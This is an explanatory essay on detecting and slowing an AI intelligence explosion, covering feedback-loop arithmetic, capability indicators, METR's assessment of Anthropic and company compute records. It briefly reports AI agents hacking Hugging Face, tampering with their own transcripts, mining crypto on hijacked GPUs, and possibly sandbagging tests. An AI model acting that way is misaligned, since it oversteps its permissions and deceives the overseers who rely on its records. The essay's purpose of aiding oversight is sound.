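# Interrupting an intelligence explosion: noticing it through compute, chips and power, and slowing it down

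## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would interrupting one mean?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do so much of the work of AI research that progress speeds up sharply, and advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. The acceleration comes from a feedback loop in which better AI systems do better research, which produces even better systems. As of late 2026 the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think the newest systems are getting close. Interrupting an intelligence explosion would require noticing the acceleration in time and being able to slow it down.

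Good (1965) made the argument long before the technology existed. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* describes a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the twentieth century ended. He called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later writers often drop.

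Good left the repetition implicit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells it out: one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each has to be better than its maker at AI research in particular. This could fail if improvements get harder to find faster than the systems get better at finding them. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worries instead that many copies of one model will converge on the same few ideas.

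### What goes into an AI model

Chips do arithmetic that is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training, and draws up to 700 watts. Companies own many kinds of chip, so analysts convert a mixed stock into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same computing speed. Ten thousand H100s running for 100 days at 40% of their top speed would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. At full power, the chips would draw 7 megawatts, not counting cooling.

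Researchers test ideas, such as a new training method or a better source of data, in small experiments. Those that work go into a large training run, which sets the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, describes two phases of training. Pretraining occupies large data centres for months and gives the model most of its abilities. Fine-tuning is shorter and adjusts the model's behaviour or improves particular skills. The finished model is then run to produce outputs for customers or the company's own staff, which is called inference. Forethought uses "software" for everything in this process except the hardware, including the training algorithms, the data and the "scaffolding", the code around a model that lets it use tools or work alongside other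 copies of itself.

Experiments, training and inference all draw on the same stock of chips, and the company decides how to divide it. With a good enough model, it can expand its research workforce by moving chips to inference and running more copies, instead of finding more human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens (word fragments) a day, and that a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would fill a researcher's working day. That would be enough to match the daily work of 20 million researchers, though they allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction.

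The figure may be too high, because it assumes that an expert-level system would need no more compute to run than today's models do. Forethought considers a case in which the first such systems need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three loops through which AI could feed back into its own development. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, data and training methods for existing chips. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies like Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the toolmaker ASML, making each new chip better. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and therefore more chips.

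They measure the room for growth in effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. The first four columns below give their account, and the last follows from what each loop requires people to buy or build.

| Loop | Delay in each round | Room to grow before physical limits | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Physical traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
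| Software | About 3 months to train a new model, less for later enhancements | About 10^12 times | About 50% | Few. The chips and buildings stay the same, and the change is in what they run |
| Chip technology | Months to bring a design into factories, many more to print a large stock | About 10^6 times | About 65% | New chip designs, factory orders, shipments, replaced hardware |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 10^5 times with energy captured on Earth | About 80% | Mines, factories, power plants, construction sites |

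Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough. In the software row, for example, they suppose that training the first AI on a par with top human experts takes 10^29 FLOP. Human learning takes something like 10^24 FLOP, so matching it would be a 100,000-fold efficiency gain. They then allow a further factor of ten million for improvement beyond the brain, which is very uncertain. The percentages also leave out regulation, conflict and anything else people might do to hinder progress.

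The order of the loops is better supported than their size. Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to start first, because software work is entirely digital and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data for automating them. This is the worst order for anyone hoping to notice from outside, because the loop likely to come first also has the shortest delays and needs no new chips or buildings.

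The algorithmic feedback loop might still fizzle out, and the hardware loops could continue without it. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, people who put most weight on algorithms expect steady progress and then an explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, while those who put most weight on chips and robots expect a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. The slower path would leave far more time to watch and react.

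### The arithmetic of speeding up

In the software loop, each improvement enlarges the automated workforce but also makes the next improvement harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in six weeks, and if the difficulty keeps growing at that slower rate, every later doubling comes sooner than the last. The tipping point between slowing down and speeding up is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

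The general version uses a single number, r: how many times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If S is software quality and E is all the research effort so far, S grows in proportion to E^r. Doubling S therefore means multiplying E by 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the workforce has meanwhile doubled too. Divide the effort by the workforce, and each doubling takes

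2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Above r = 1 this factor is less than one and progress accelerates. Below r = 1 progress slows. Here is the formula at work with a first doubling of three months:

| r | Length of successive doublings, in months | Total gain after 6 months | Total gain after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3, 4.0, 5.4 | 3.4 times | 7.6 times |
| 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 4 times | 16 times |
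| 1.5 | 3, 2.4, 1.9 | 4.9 times | about 190 times |

After six months, the explosive case is barely ahead of steady growth, and noisy measurements would make the two hard to tell apart. After twelve months, it is ahead by more than ten times.

A fizzle, as in the r = 0.7 row, can still be fast. Forethought gives an example with the same r but a first doubling that takes one month, and software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year.

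Taken literally, the r = 1.5 row ends in absurdity. The doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 14.5 months. Chan and colleagues say that real constraints rule this out, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. Ord gives a more exact reason. Every trip around the loop takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time, and if that time can't shrink towards zero then only a finite number of trips fit into any period. Ord finds it plausible that growth would climb from its human-driven rate to a much faster but steady machine-driven rate, and then level off as it neared some ceiling. (Ord also uses the letter r, for a different exponent, though there too the threshold is 1.)

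A deeper worry is that the formula assumes more copies can always substitute for more capable ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that on this view some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe. If the objection is right, adding copies speeds up research less than the formula implies, and making each copy more capable may speed it up more, so r could be too high or too low. Published estimates mostly put r somewhat above 1, with wide error bars. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that a shortage of compute for experiments could block the software loop however large the workforce grows.

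### Two things people call "runaway" AI

In one kind of intelligence explosion, people deliberately hand AI research over to AI systems. A company gives its systems more of the work because they are good at it and rivals are doing the same, and progress outpaces anyone's ability to check the results. No system disobeys, managers approve every chip-hour, and anyone with access to the company's budgets can see the change. It is difficult to interrupt because the people best placed to stop it are the ones who ordered it.

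In the other, an AI system takes something without permission, such as computing power, network access or credentials. This has already happened on a small scale. Chan and colleagues report that in 2026 OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal agents to work on cybersecurity evaluations, each supposedly in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, accessed the internet without authorization and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Hardly anyone at a company would argue for letting such behavior continue, so the hard part is detecting it, especially when the system is altering the records.

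An unauthorized AI system and a deliberate acceleration of AI research can each occur without the other, even when the acceleration is large, but they can also occur together. As people step back from the research, they lose the chances and the expertise to catch problems. Chan and colleagues worry that a misaligned system (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) could then corrupt the training of its successors.

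### What an interruption has to do

Interrupting an intelligence explosion means deliberately slowing it enough that people can examine each new system before it helps build the next. This could mean a complete halt, a temporary pause, or a limit on how much capabilities may rise in a month. Forethought also raises the possibility of a policy that keeps growth close to the r = 1 line, tightening when progress speeds up and loosening when it slows, roughly as governments did with COVID restrictions.

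Any of these requires four things, in order: a signal, a judgement, the authority to respond, and an effective action.

Someone has to notice an intelligence explosion before anyone can interrupt it. AI companies use their strongest systems internally before releasing them, and Chan and colleagues note that a large part of AI research could become automated without anyone outside the companies seeing it.

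Someone then has to judge what the signal means. A jump in research output might be the start of a loop or the result of one good idea that won't be repeated, and the six-month column above suggests how similar the two could look. There is no agreed test, and Chan and colleagues concede that making "intelligence explosion" measurable is still future work.

An engineer may recognise an intelligence explosion from a graph but have no power to stop a training run, while a regulator with that power may never see the graph. Chan and colleagues want governments to decide on such powers beforehand, because an explosion would outpace normal policymaking. They also warn that a badly designed power might let a government slow every company except the one it favours.

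Finally, the action has to reach whatever is driving the acceleration. Cutting off the supply of new chips would stall the hardware loops, but it might not stop the software loop, since Forethought's thirtyfold example assumes a fixed stock of chips from the start. Pausing automated research jobs would target the software loop, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work out ways to do this with data centre operators and AI companies. Neither measure would retrieve a system that had already copied itself onto somebody else's computers.

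If any one of these four steps fails, the whole effort fails. Delay can also defeat it, because the steps happen one after another and their delays add up. In the r = 1.5 case, if six months pass between the first signal and the final action, the software is by then about five times better than when the signal arrived. If a year passes, it is about 190 times better.

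## How would anyone know that AI research is speeding itself up?

Catching an intelligence explosion early requires finding out whether AI progress has sped up and whether AI is the cause. Test scores can help show whether progress has sped up, but identifying the cause requires records of how AI companies work, and most of those are private. By late 2026, there was fairly good evidence that one company, Anthropic, was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and weaker evidence about why.

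*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) lists indicators that people could watch. The list came out of a closed workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. It includes tests of general ability, tests of specific AI research skills, and signs inside the companies, such as how they divide their research spending, whom they hire and how often people check the AI's work. Tests can give early warning, because a model can usually do a job before a company trusts it to. The signs inside companies come later but reflect real work.

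### What people measure

The best-known measure is the task time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tracks it mostly with software tasks. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, and a 2026 update found a faster trend. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

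METR's tasks mostly have checkable answers, but much of AI research doesn't. Toner and colleagues call such work "messy" because the instructions are vague, the job depends on a lot of context or on other people, and the result is hard to score. They also think that a high degree of automation would require AI to reliably complete tasks several months long, which is far beyond finishing a 12-hour task half the time.

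A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it can still measure progress after models have mastered the easier tests. The research group Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic and OpenAI have their own versions. A single score means little by itself, so analysts check whether the slope, in points per year, has become steeper. A steeper slope shows that models are improving faster, but not why.

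The share of research work done by AI is a more direct measure of what would cause a speed-up. The crudest way to estimate it is to count code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Toner and colleagues suggest better questions, such as how often a human has to step in, and for what fraction of improvements the AI would deserve to be first author.

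Even a perfect measure of AI's share of research work wouldn't show how much faster research is going. Suppose AI does 80% of the work instantly and people need as long as before for the other 20%. Research then goes five times faster, and improving AI's part can't speed it up further. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Toner and colleagues describe it as one way automation could stall short of an explosion. They also describe a case in which people keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do yet, so research may speed up a great deal while humans stay central to it.

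Research output per unit of compute is the most direct measure of software progress. Researchers choose a target, usually a training loss (roughly, the model's average error in predicting its training data), and measure how much less compute a new method needs to reach it. A method that needs half as much has a "compute multiplier" of two. If a company finds multipliers faster than it used to, its software progress is accelerating. However, only the company can see these numbers, which would be valuable to its competitors.

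Outsiders also need to know how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. Toner and colleagues point out that a company may hold back its best model for longer if it gives the company a research advantage, so the public record could fall further behind just as progress picks up. This gap has already affected the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the trend changed just once, with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but that argument no longer works when the unreleased models are included.

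### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to answer both questions for one company. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to list on the stock market, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor was given the chance, Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast,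 Mostly Redacted*. But it learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence they saw, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

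The confidence interval covers error in each model's score, Brinsa explains, but not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption gives estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean there was hardly any acceleration.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later pace look better than it is. But the newest unreleased models stayed on the steeper line, which makes a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

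METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible, and thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff don't agree on the 80% figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

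Staff also said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how such a large figure could be consistent with only a doubling. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capabilities grow through more training compute and better software. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Improving software takes both labour and compute for experiments. If those matter equally and only labour has sped up, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas first, so keeping up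 the faster pace takes ever more labour, which brings Cotra's estimate to about 10 times.

The match with the polls is only weak support for the calculation. People voted with emoji reactions, METR treats the result as very loose evidence, and slightly different assumptions would change Cotra's answer a lot. But the calculation explains why researchers could feel that AI has transformed their work while the models improve only twice as fast.

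Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information and did so heavily. METR says that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers accelerate. That worry is reasonable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would also show others how to do it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

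The public can examine the benchmark slope, which ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, but has to trust METR on the rest. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The exact size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. As Cotra describes it, progress has to be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI has to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's public risk report of August put the speed-up from AI at less than double, as Brinsa recounts. The private version that METR read had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated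 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and no existing method can tell 1.97 from 2. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

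### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on AI research automation, but most of them measure activity, which can grow much faster than the models improve.

The timing of the rise in Anthropic's code output per engineer is more informative than its size. It was flat from 2021 to 2024, started rising in 2025, once Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, as models became able to work alone for longer. This pattern suggests that AI caused the increase, but a company could write far more code without improving its models any faster.

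Staff surveys have their own problems. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, that relied on one. It criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low but based that conclusion on other evidence, and it asked for more leading indicators.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI's agents were doing three days of work for every day its human researchers worked. But *Research acceleration* warns that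 overall progress probably won't keep pace with such numbers, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), describes coding agents that are speeding up research but still perform unevenly. It tracks how much researchers use the agents, how they divide their time, how much code they change and how many experiments they run, along with OpenAI's version of the ECI. Of these, only the index measures how good the models are. According to the September post, humans at OpenAI still choose the research priorities, pick which ideas to follow and decide when to scale a system up. The loop could not run by itself while humans still made those decisions.

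### Can AI come up with the ideas?

Toner and colleagues rank AI research skills in four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. Full automation requires the top levels, but evidence about them may arrive only shortly before it happens, so they suggest tracking how quickly models move from one level to the next. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for the top two.

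Such benchmarks are hard to build. A realistic test of research ideas would need something like a company's own code, datasets and records of past experiments, which companies keep private. A test could be built from public material instead, but models may have seen that material in training. Scoring is also difficult, because it may take months to find out whether a research direction is good.

### Why a bend in the trend is hard to confirm

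A speed-up appears on a chart as a bend in the trend, with few data points on either side. Understanding AI lists the time horizons of some leading models, and the doubling times below are calculated from those figures and the models' release dates.

| Period | Time horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to o1 (December 2024) | 4 minutes to 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| o1 to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 3.7 months |
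| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 hours to 12 hours | 3.0 months |

Each row is based on only two models, so the apparent steady acceleration may be misleading. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 8 hours, the last doubling time would be 4.2 months and the trend would seem to be slowing again. METR had only six data points from 2024 onwards when it first suspected a faster trend, and it needed more models and longer tasks to confirm it.

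The estimated speedup depends just as much on where the bend is placed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) gives Anthropic's estimates for its capability index with the bend at two different models. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With it at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The larger factor comes mostly from one jump, to Mythos Preview, two months after Opus 4.6. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged at the time that AI's help to researchers probably wasn't enough to explain that jump, and looked to the next three to six months for better evidence.

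Epoch AI looked for a break in the trends of four capability measures. It found one in three of them, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, fitted a single straight line. Progress there may really have been steady, because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which may be too few to reveal a break.

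An intelligence explosion would be even harder to recognise, because its pace has to keep rising. METR's main estimate compares two average slopes, so it can't distinguish a company that has moved to a faster steady rate from one that is still accelerating. In the r = 1.5 example from the previous section, software goes through only about 15% more doublings in the first six months than it would under steady growth. An estimate with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 couldn't detect that difference.

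Benchmarks also become less informative as scores approach the maximum. A model that goes from 96% to 98% on a test has halved its errors but gained only two points, so a real acceleration can look like a plateau. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way. New tests give scores room to rise again, but analysts then have to link the old scale to the new one, which can create a false change in the trend or hide a real one.

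More compute is the main rival to AI as an explanation. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments use chips too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test will give them more compute to test them with. Tadepalli borrows a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

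software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI multiplies labour by some factor and the company multiplies research compute by the same factor, AI gets 55% of the credit. Multiplying METR's 80% by this 55% cuts AI's share to 44%.

The argument depends on Anthropic having obtained the chips. It would have had to buy them or take them from training and customers, and if that became expensive quickly, research compute would have lagged behind and AI's share would move back towards 80%. Monthly figures for research compute would largely settle the question. AI also gave the company its reason to move the chips, so even on Tadepalli's account the acceleration starts with AI. The remedy would differ, though, because limits on research compute would have more effect.

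Finally, a model may score lower on a test than it could, either because the testers gave it poor tools or because it deliberately underperforms. If that happened on tests of AI research skill, the measured trend would flatten while models' real ability kept growing.

### The sceptical case

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer and novelist Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself but denies that the feedback loop is anywhere near strong enough to run away. On the best current data, the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Large reported contributions from AI lead to much smaller gains in capability, because each advance is harder than the last and keeping the same pace takes exponentially more resources. On this view, companies may need better AI simply to avoid slowing down. Naam also saw no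 sign of runaway acceleration.

METR's assessment, published less than six weeks later, weakens that last point, because progress does seem to have accelerated, at least at Anthropic. It weakens the claim about the strength of the loop much less, because a loop below the tipping point can still double the pace of progress for a while, as it did in the fizzling case in the previous section. Cotra's arithmetic even gives Naam some support, since it takes about ten times the labour to get twice the progress.

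Cotra draws the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic. If better models keep multiplying researchers' labour, the speed-up compounds, and a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) within a year. Whether this happens depends on whether each generation of models adds labour faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find, and the published data don't show whether it does. Noah Smith, whose blog carried Naam's essay, doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because he thinks AI is improving so quickly that it will probably become strongly superhuman at most things even without an explosion. But the dispute matters a great deal to anyone who needs time to respond, because it concerns whether they would have one year or many.

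Forecasts of AI progress have a poor record, as Naam acknowledges, and people have repeatedly underestimated it. Greenblatt, who takes the possibility of an explosion seriously, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

More data would help, but it might not settle the question. Toner and colleagues found at their workshop that people who expected an explosion and people who expected a plateau could each explain away the other side's evidence. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those expecting a plateau saw a limit on the models' general intelligence, while those expecting an explosion blamed poor software tools that would soon be fixed. When AI took over more research tasks, those expecting an explosion saw AI research speeding itself up. Those expecting a plateau thought companies were automating the tasks that were easiest to specify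 and check, and that harder tasks would hold up progress later. Because a bottleneck that hasn't appeared yet is hard to distinguish from one that doesn't exist, Toner and colleagues warn that it may be difficult either to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

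## What does runaway compute use look like inside an AI company?

An AI company knows far more about its own compute than any outsider does, because it has to decide which jobs run on which chips. If managers moved most of the chips into automated research, several internal records would show the change within a day. Unauthorised use is harder to see. When AI agents misused computers at OpenAI and at a research team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, staff learned of it mainly through security alerts rather than through compute records.

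### How a company keeps track of its chips

Researchers usually submit a job to a scheduler, a program that manages the queue for a cluster of machines. They specify how many chips the job needs, how urgent it is and which team's quota to use. The scheduler checks that quota (the compute that managers have granted the team), waits until enough chips are free, starts the job, and logs when it began and ended. Companies usually measure compute use in chip-hours, so 1,000 chips running for a day use 24,000 chip-hours.

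*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from the Alibaba-linked team, describes a system of this kind for AI agents in training. A central program admits jobs, assigns them resources and takes the resources back when the jobs end. It can handle up to tens of thousands of test environments at once. A second program runs on each machine and manages its hardware, and a third controls which outside addresses the agents may contact.

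A scheduler's log shows only who had the chips. Utilisation records give some information about what the chips did, but "utilisation" can mean several things. A cluster might have 100% of its chips assigned to jobs and 90% of them busy, but use only 30% of their theoretical top speed for useful arithmetic. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35% for that last figure during pretraining, and less for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. Experiments also waste more chip time than large training runs, because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug, and chips wait between runs.

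Network logs record which machines contacted which addresses, and power meters record how much electricity a rack or a hall draws. Power readings can show whether a chip is busy or idle, but two jobs that work a chip equally hard draw about the same power, whatever their purpose.

Whether compute is used for training or inference doesn't reliably show its purpose. In reinforcement learning, generating a model's attempts at tasks often takes about 70% of the time, according to earlier studies that *Let It Flow* cites. This step is technically inference. An AI agent that writes code for the company's researchers also uses inference, perhaps with the same model that customers use. A report that divides compute only into training and inference could therefore miss an intelligence explosion. To help detect one, it would have to separate work for customers from work on the next model.

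### Where the compute goes now

Companies seldom publish how much of their research and development (R&D) compute spending goes on the final training runs of released models, so the best figures come from documents for investors. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated how much of it went on final training runs, using the FLOP in each run and the chips' speed, utilisation and hourly price. They compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

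Epoch AI derived 2025 figures for Anthropic from press reports. Anthropic later reported $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 in its filing for a stock market listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers.

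| Company and period | R&D compute | Final training runs as a share of R&D compute | Compute for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | – |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | – |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about $4.1 billion | – | about $2.7 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | – | less than a third of the total |

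The percentages for final runs have wide error bars. For example, MiniMax's falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded. But at all three companies, most R&D compute went to other work, such as running experiments, generating synthetic training data and training models that were never released. A software intelligence explosion would probably begin in this part of the budget, as thousands of modest jobs, so someone watching only for one enormous training run could miss it.

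These figures also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Its 2024 split may therefore no longer hold.

Anthropic's figures suggest that its research compute has grown fast. If more than half of its compute bill for the first half of the year went to R&D, its monthly spending on R&D compute was more than double the 2025 level. This fits Tadepalli's suggestion that research compute explains part of Anthropic's acceleration, though a doubling doesn't show that spending grew faster than it did the year before.

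Meanwhile, customers became much cheaper to serve. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 60 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026 inference took less than a third of its compute bill, which was under 19 cents per dollar on revenue of $16.3 billion. The two figures come from different sources, and price changes may account for some of the fall. But the fall shows how a company could devote more of its chips to research without obviously neglecting its customers.

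### Doubling research without a new chip

Suppose a company's data centres draw a steady 1,000 megawatts, and each H100-equivalent needs 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power. The company then has 800,000 H100-equivalents. Research uses 40% of them and customers use the rest, until managers raise the research share to 80%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Metered power | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
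| Total chips | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Research | 400 MW, 320,000 chips | 800 MW, 640,000 chips |
| Customers | 600 MW, 480,000 chips | 200 MW, 160,000 chips |

Research compute doubles while the number of chips and the metered power stay the same. Power use could even fall slightly if the new experiments leave chips idle more often than serving customers did.

Under the formula Tadepalli borrows, doubling research compute makes software progress about 1.37 times as fast (2^0.45). If the company also doubles its research labour by using some of the extra chips to run twice as many AI researchers, progress becomes twice as fast.

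Several internal records would show the shift:

- The quota table would show research going from 320,000 to 640,000 chips, along with the date and who approved it.
- The scheduler's log would show research use rising from about 7.7 million to 15.4 million chip-hours a day. It could also show how many of those jobs came from AI agents and how many from people.
- Internal usage records would show how many tokens the company's own staff and agents consumed, including on unreleased models.
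- Records from the customer service side would show two-thirds fewer chips. The company would have to tighten usage limits, raise prices or answer each request with less compute.
- The financial accounts would show costs moving from serving customers to R&D.

Customers might notice tighter usage limits, but not if each request now needed only a third as much compute. Investors would find out late. Anthropic's figures for the six months to 30 June became public in October, and a half-year average can hide a recent change. If the company in the example had made its switch on 1 June, the research share for the half-year would have been only 47%.

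Shifting compute to research can speed it up only so far. A company that starts with 40% of its compute in research can multiply that amount by at most 2.5, and one that starts at two-thirds can multiply it by at most 1.5. After that, on the same chips, it would have to get more out of each chip-hour. The quota table would then stop changing even if the software loop was taking hold and progress kept accelerating. Managers who watched only the research share might miss this, so they would also need to track research results per chip-hour.

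None of these records would set off an alarm, because managers had approved the change. Managers might well welcome it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, Anthropic's core business plan and warning that the company will otherwise lose to rivals. Managers could also move the chips back. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the government to encourage them to do so if automated research becomes too dangerous.

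### ROME and the stolen chip time

An AI agent can misuse the chips its own job already has, without needing more chips or a bigger quota. *Let It Flow* reports this happening during the training of ROME, a model for multi-step coding tasks. ROME is fairly small, with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*.

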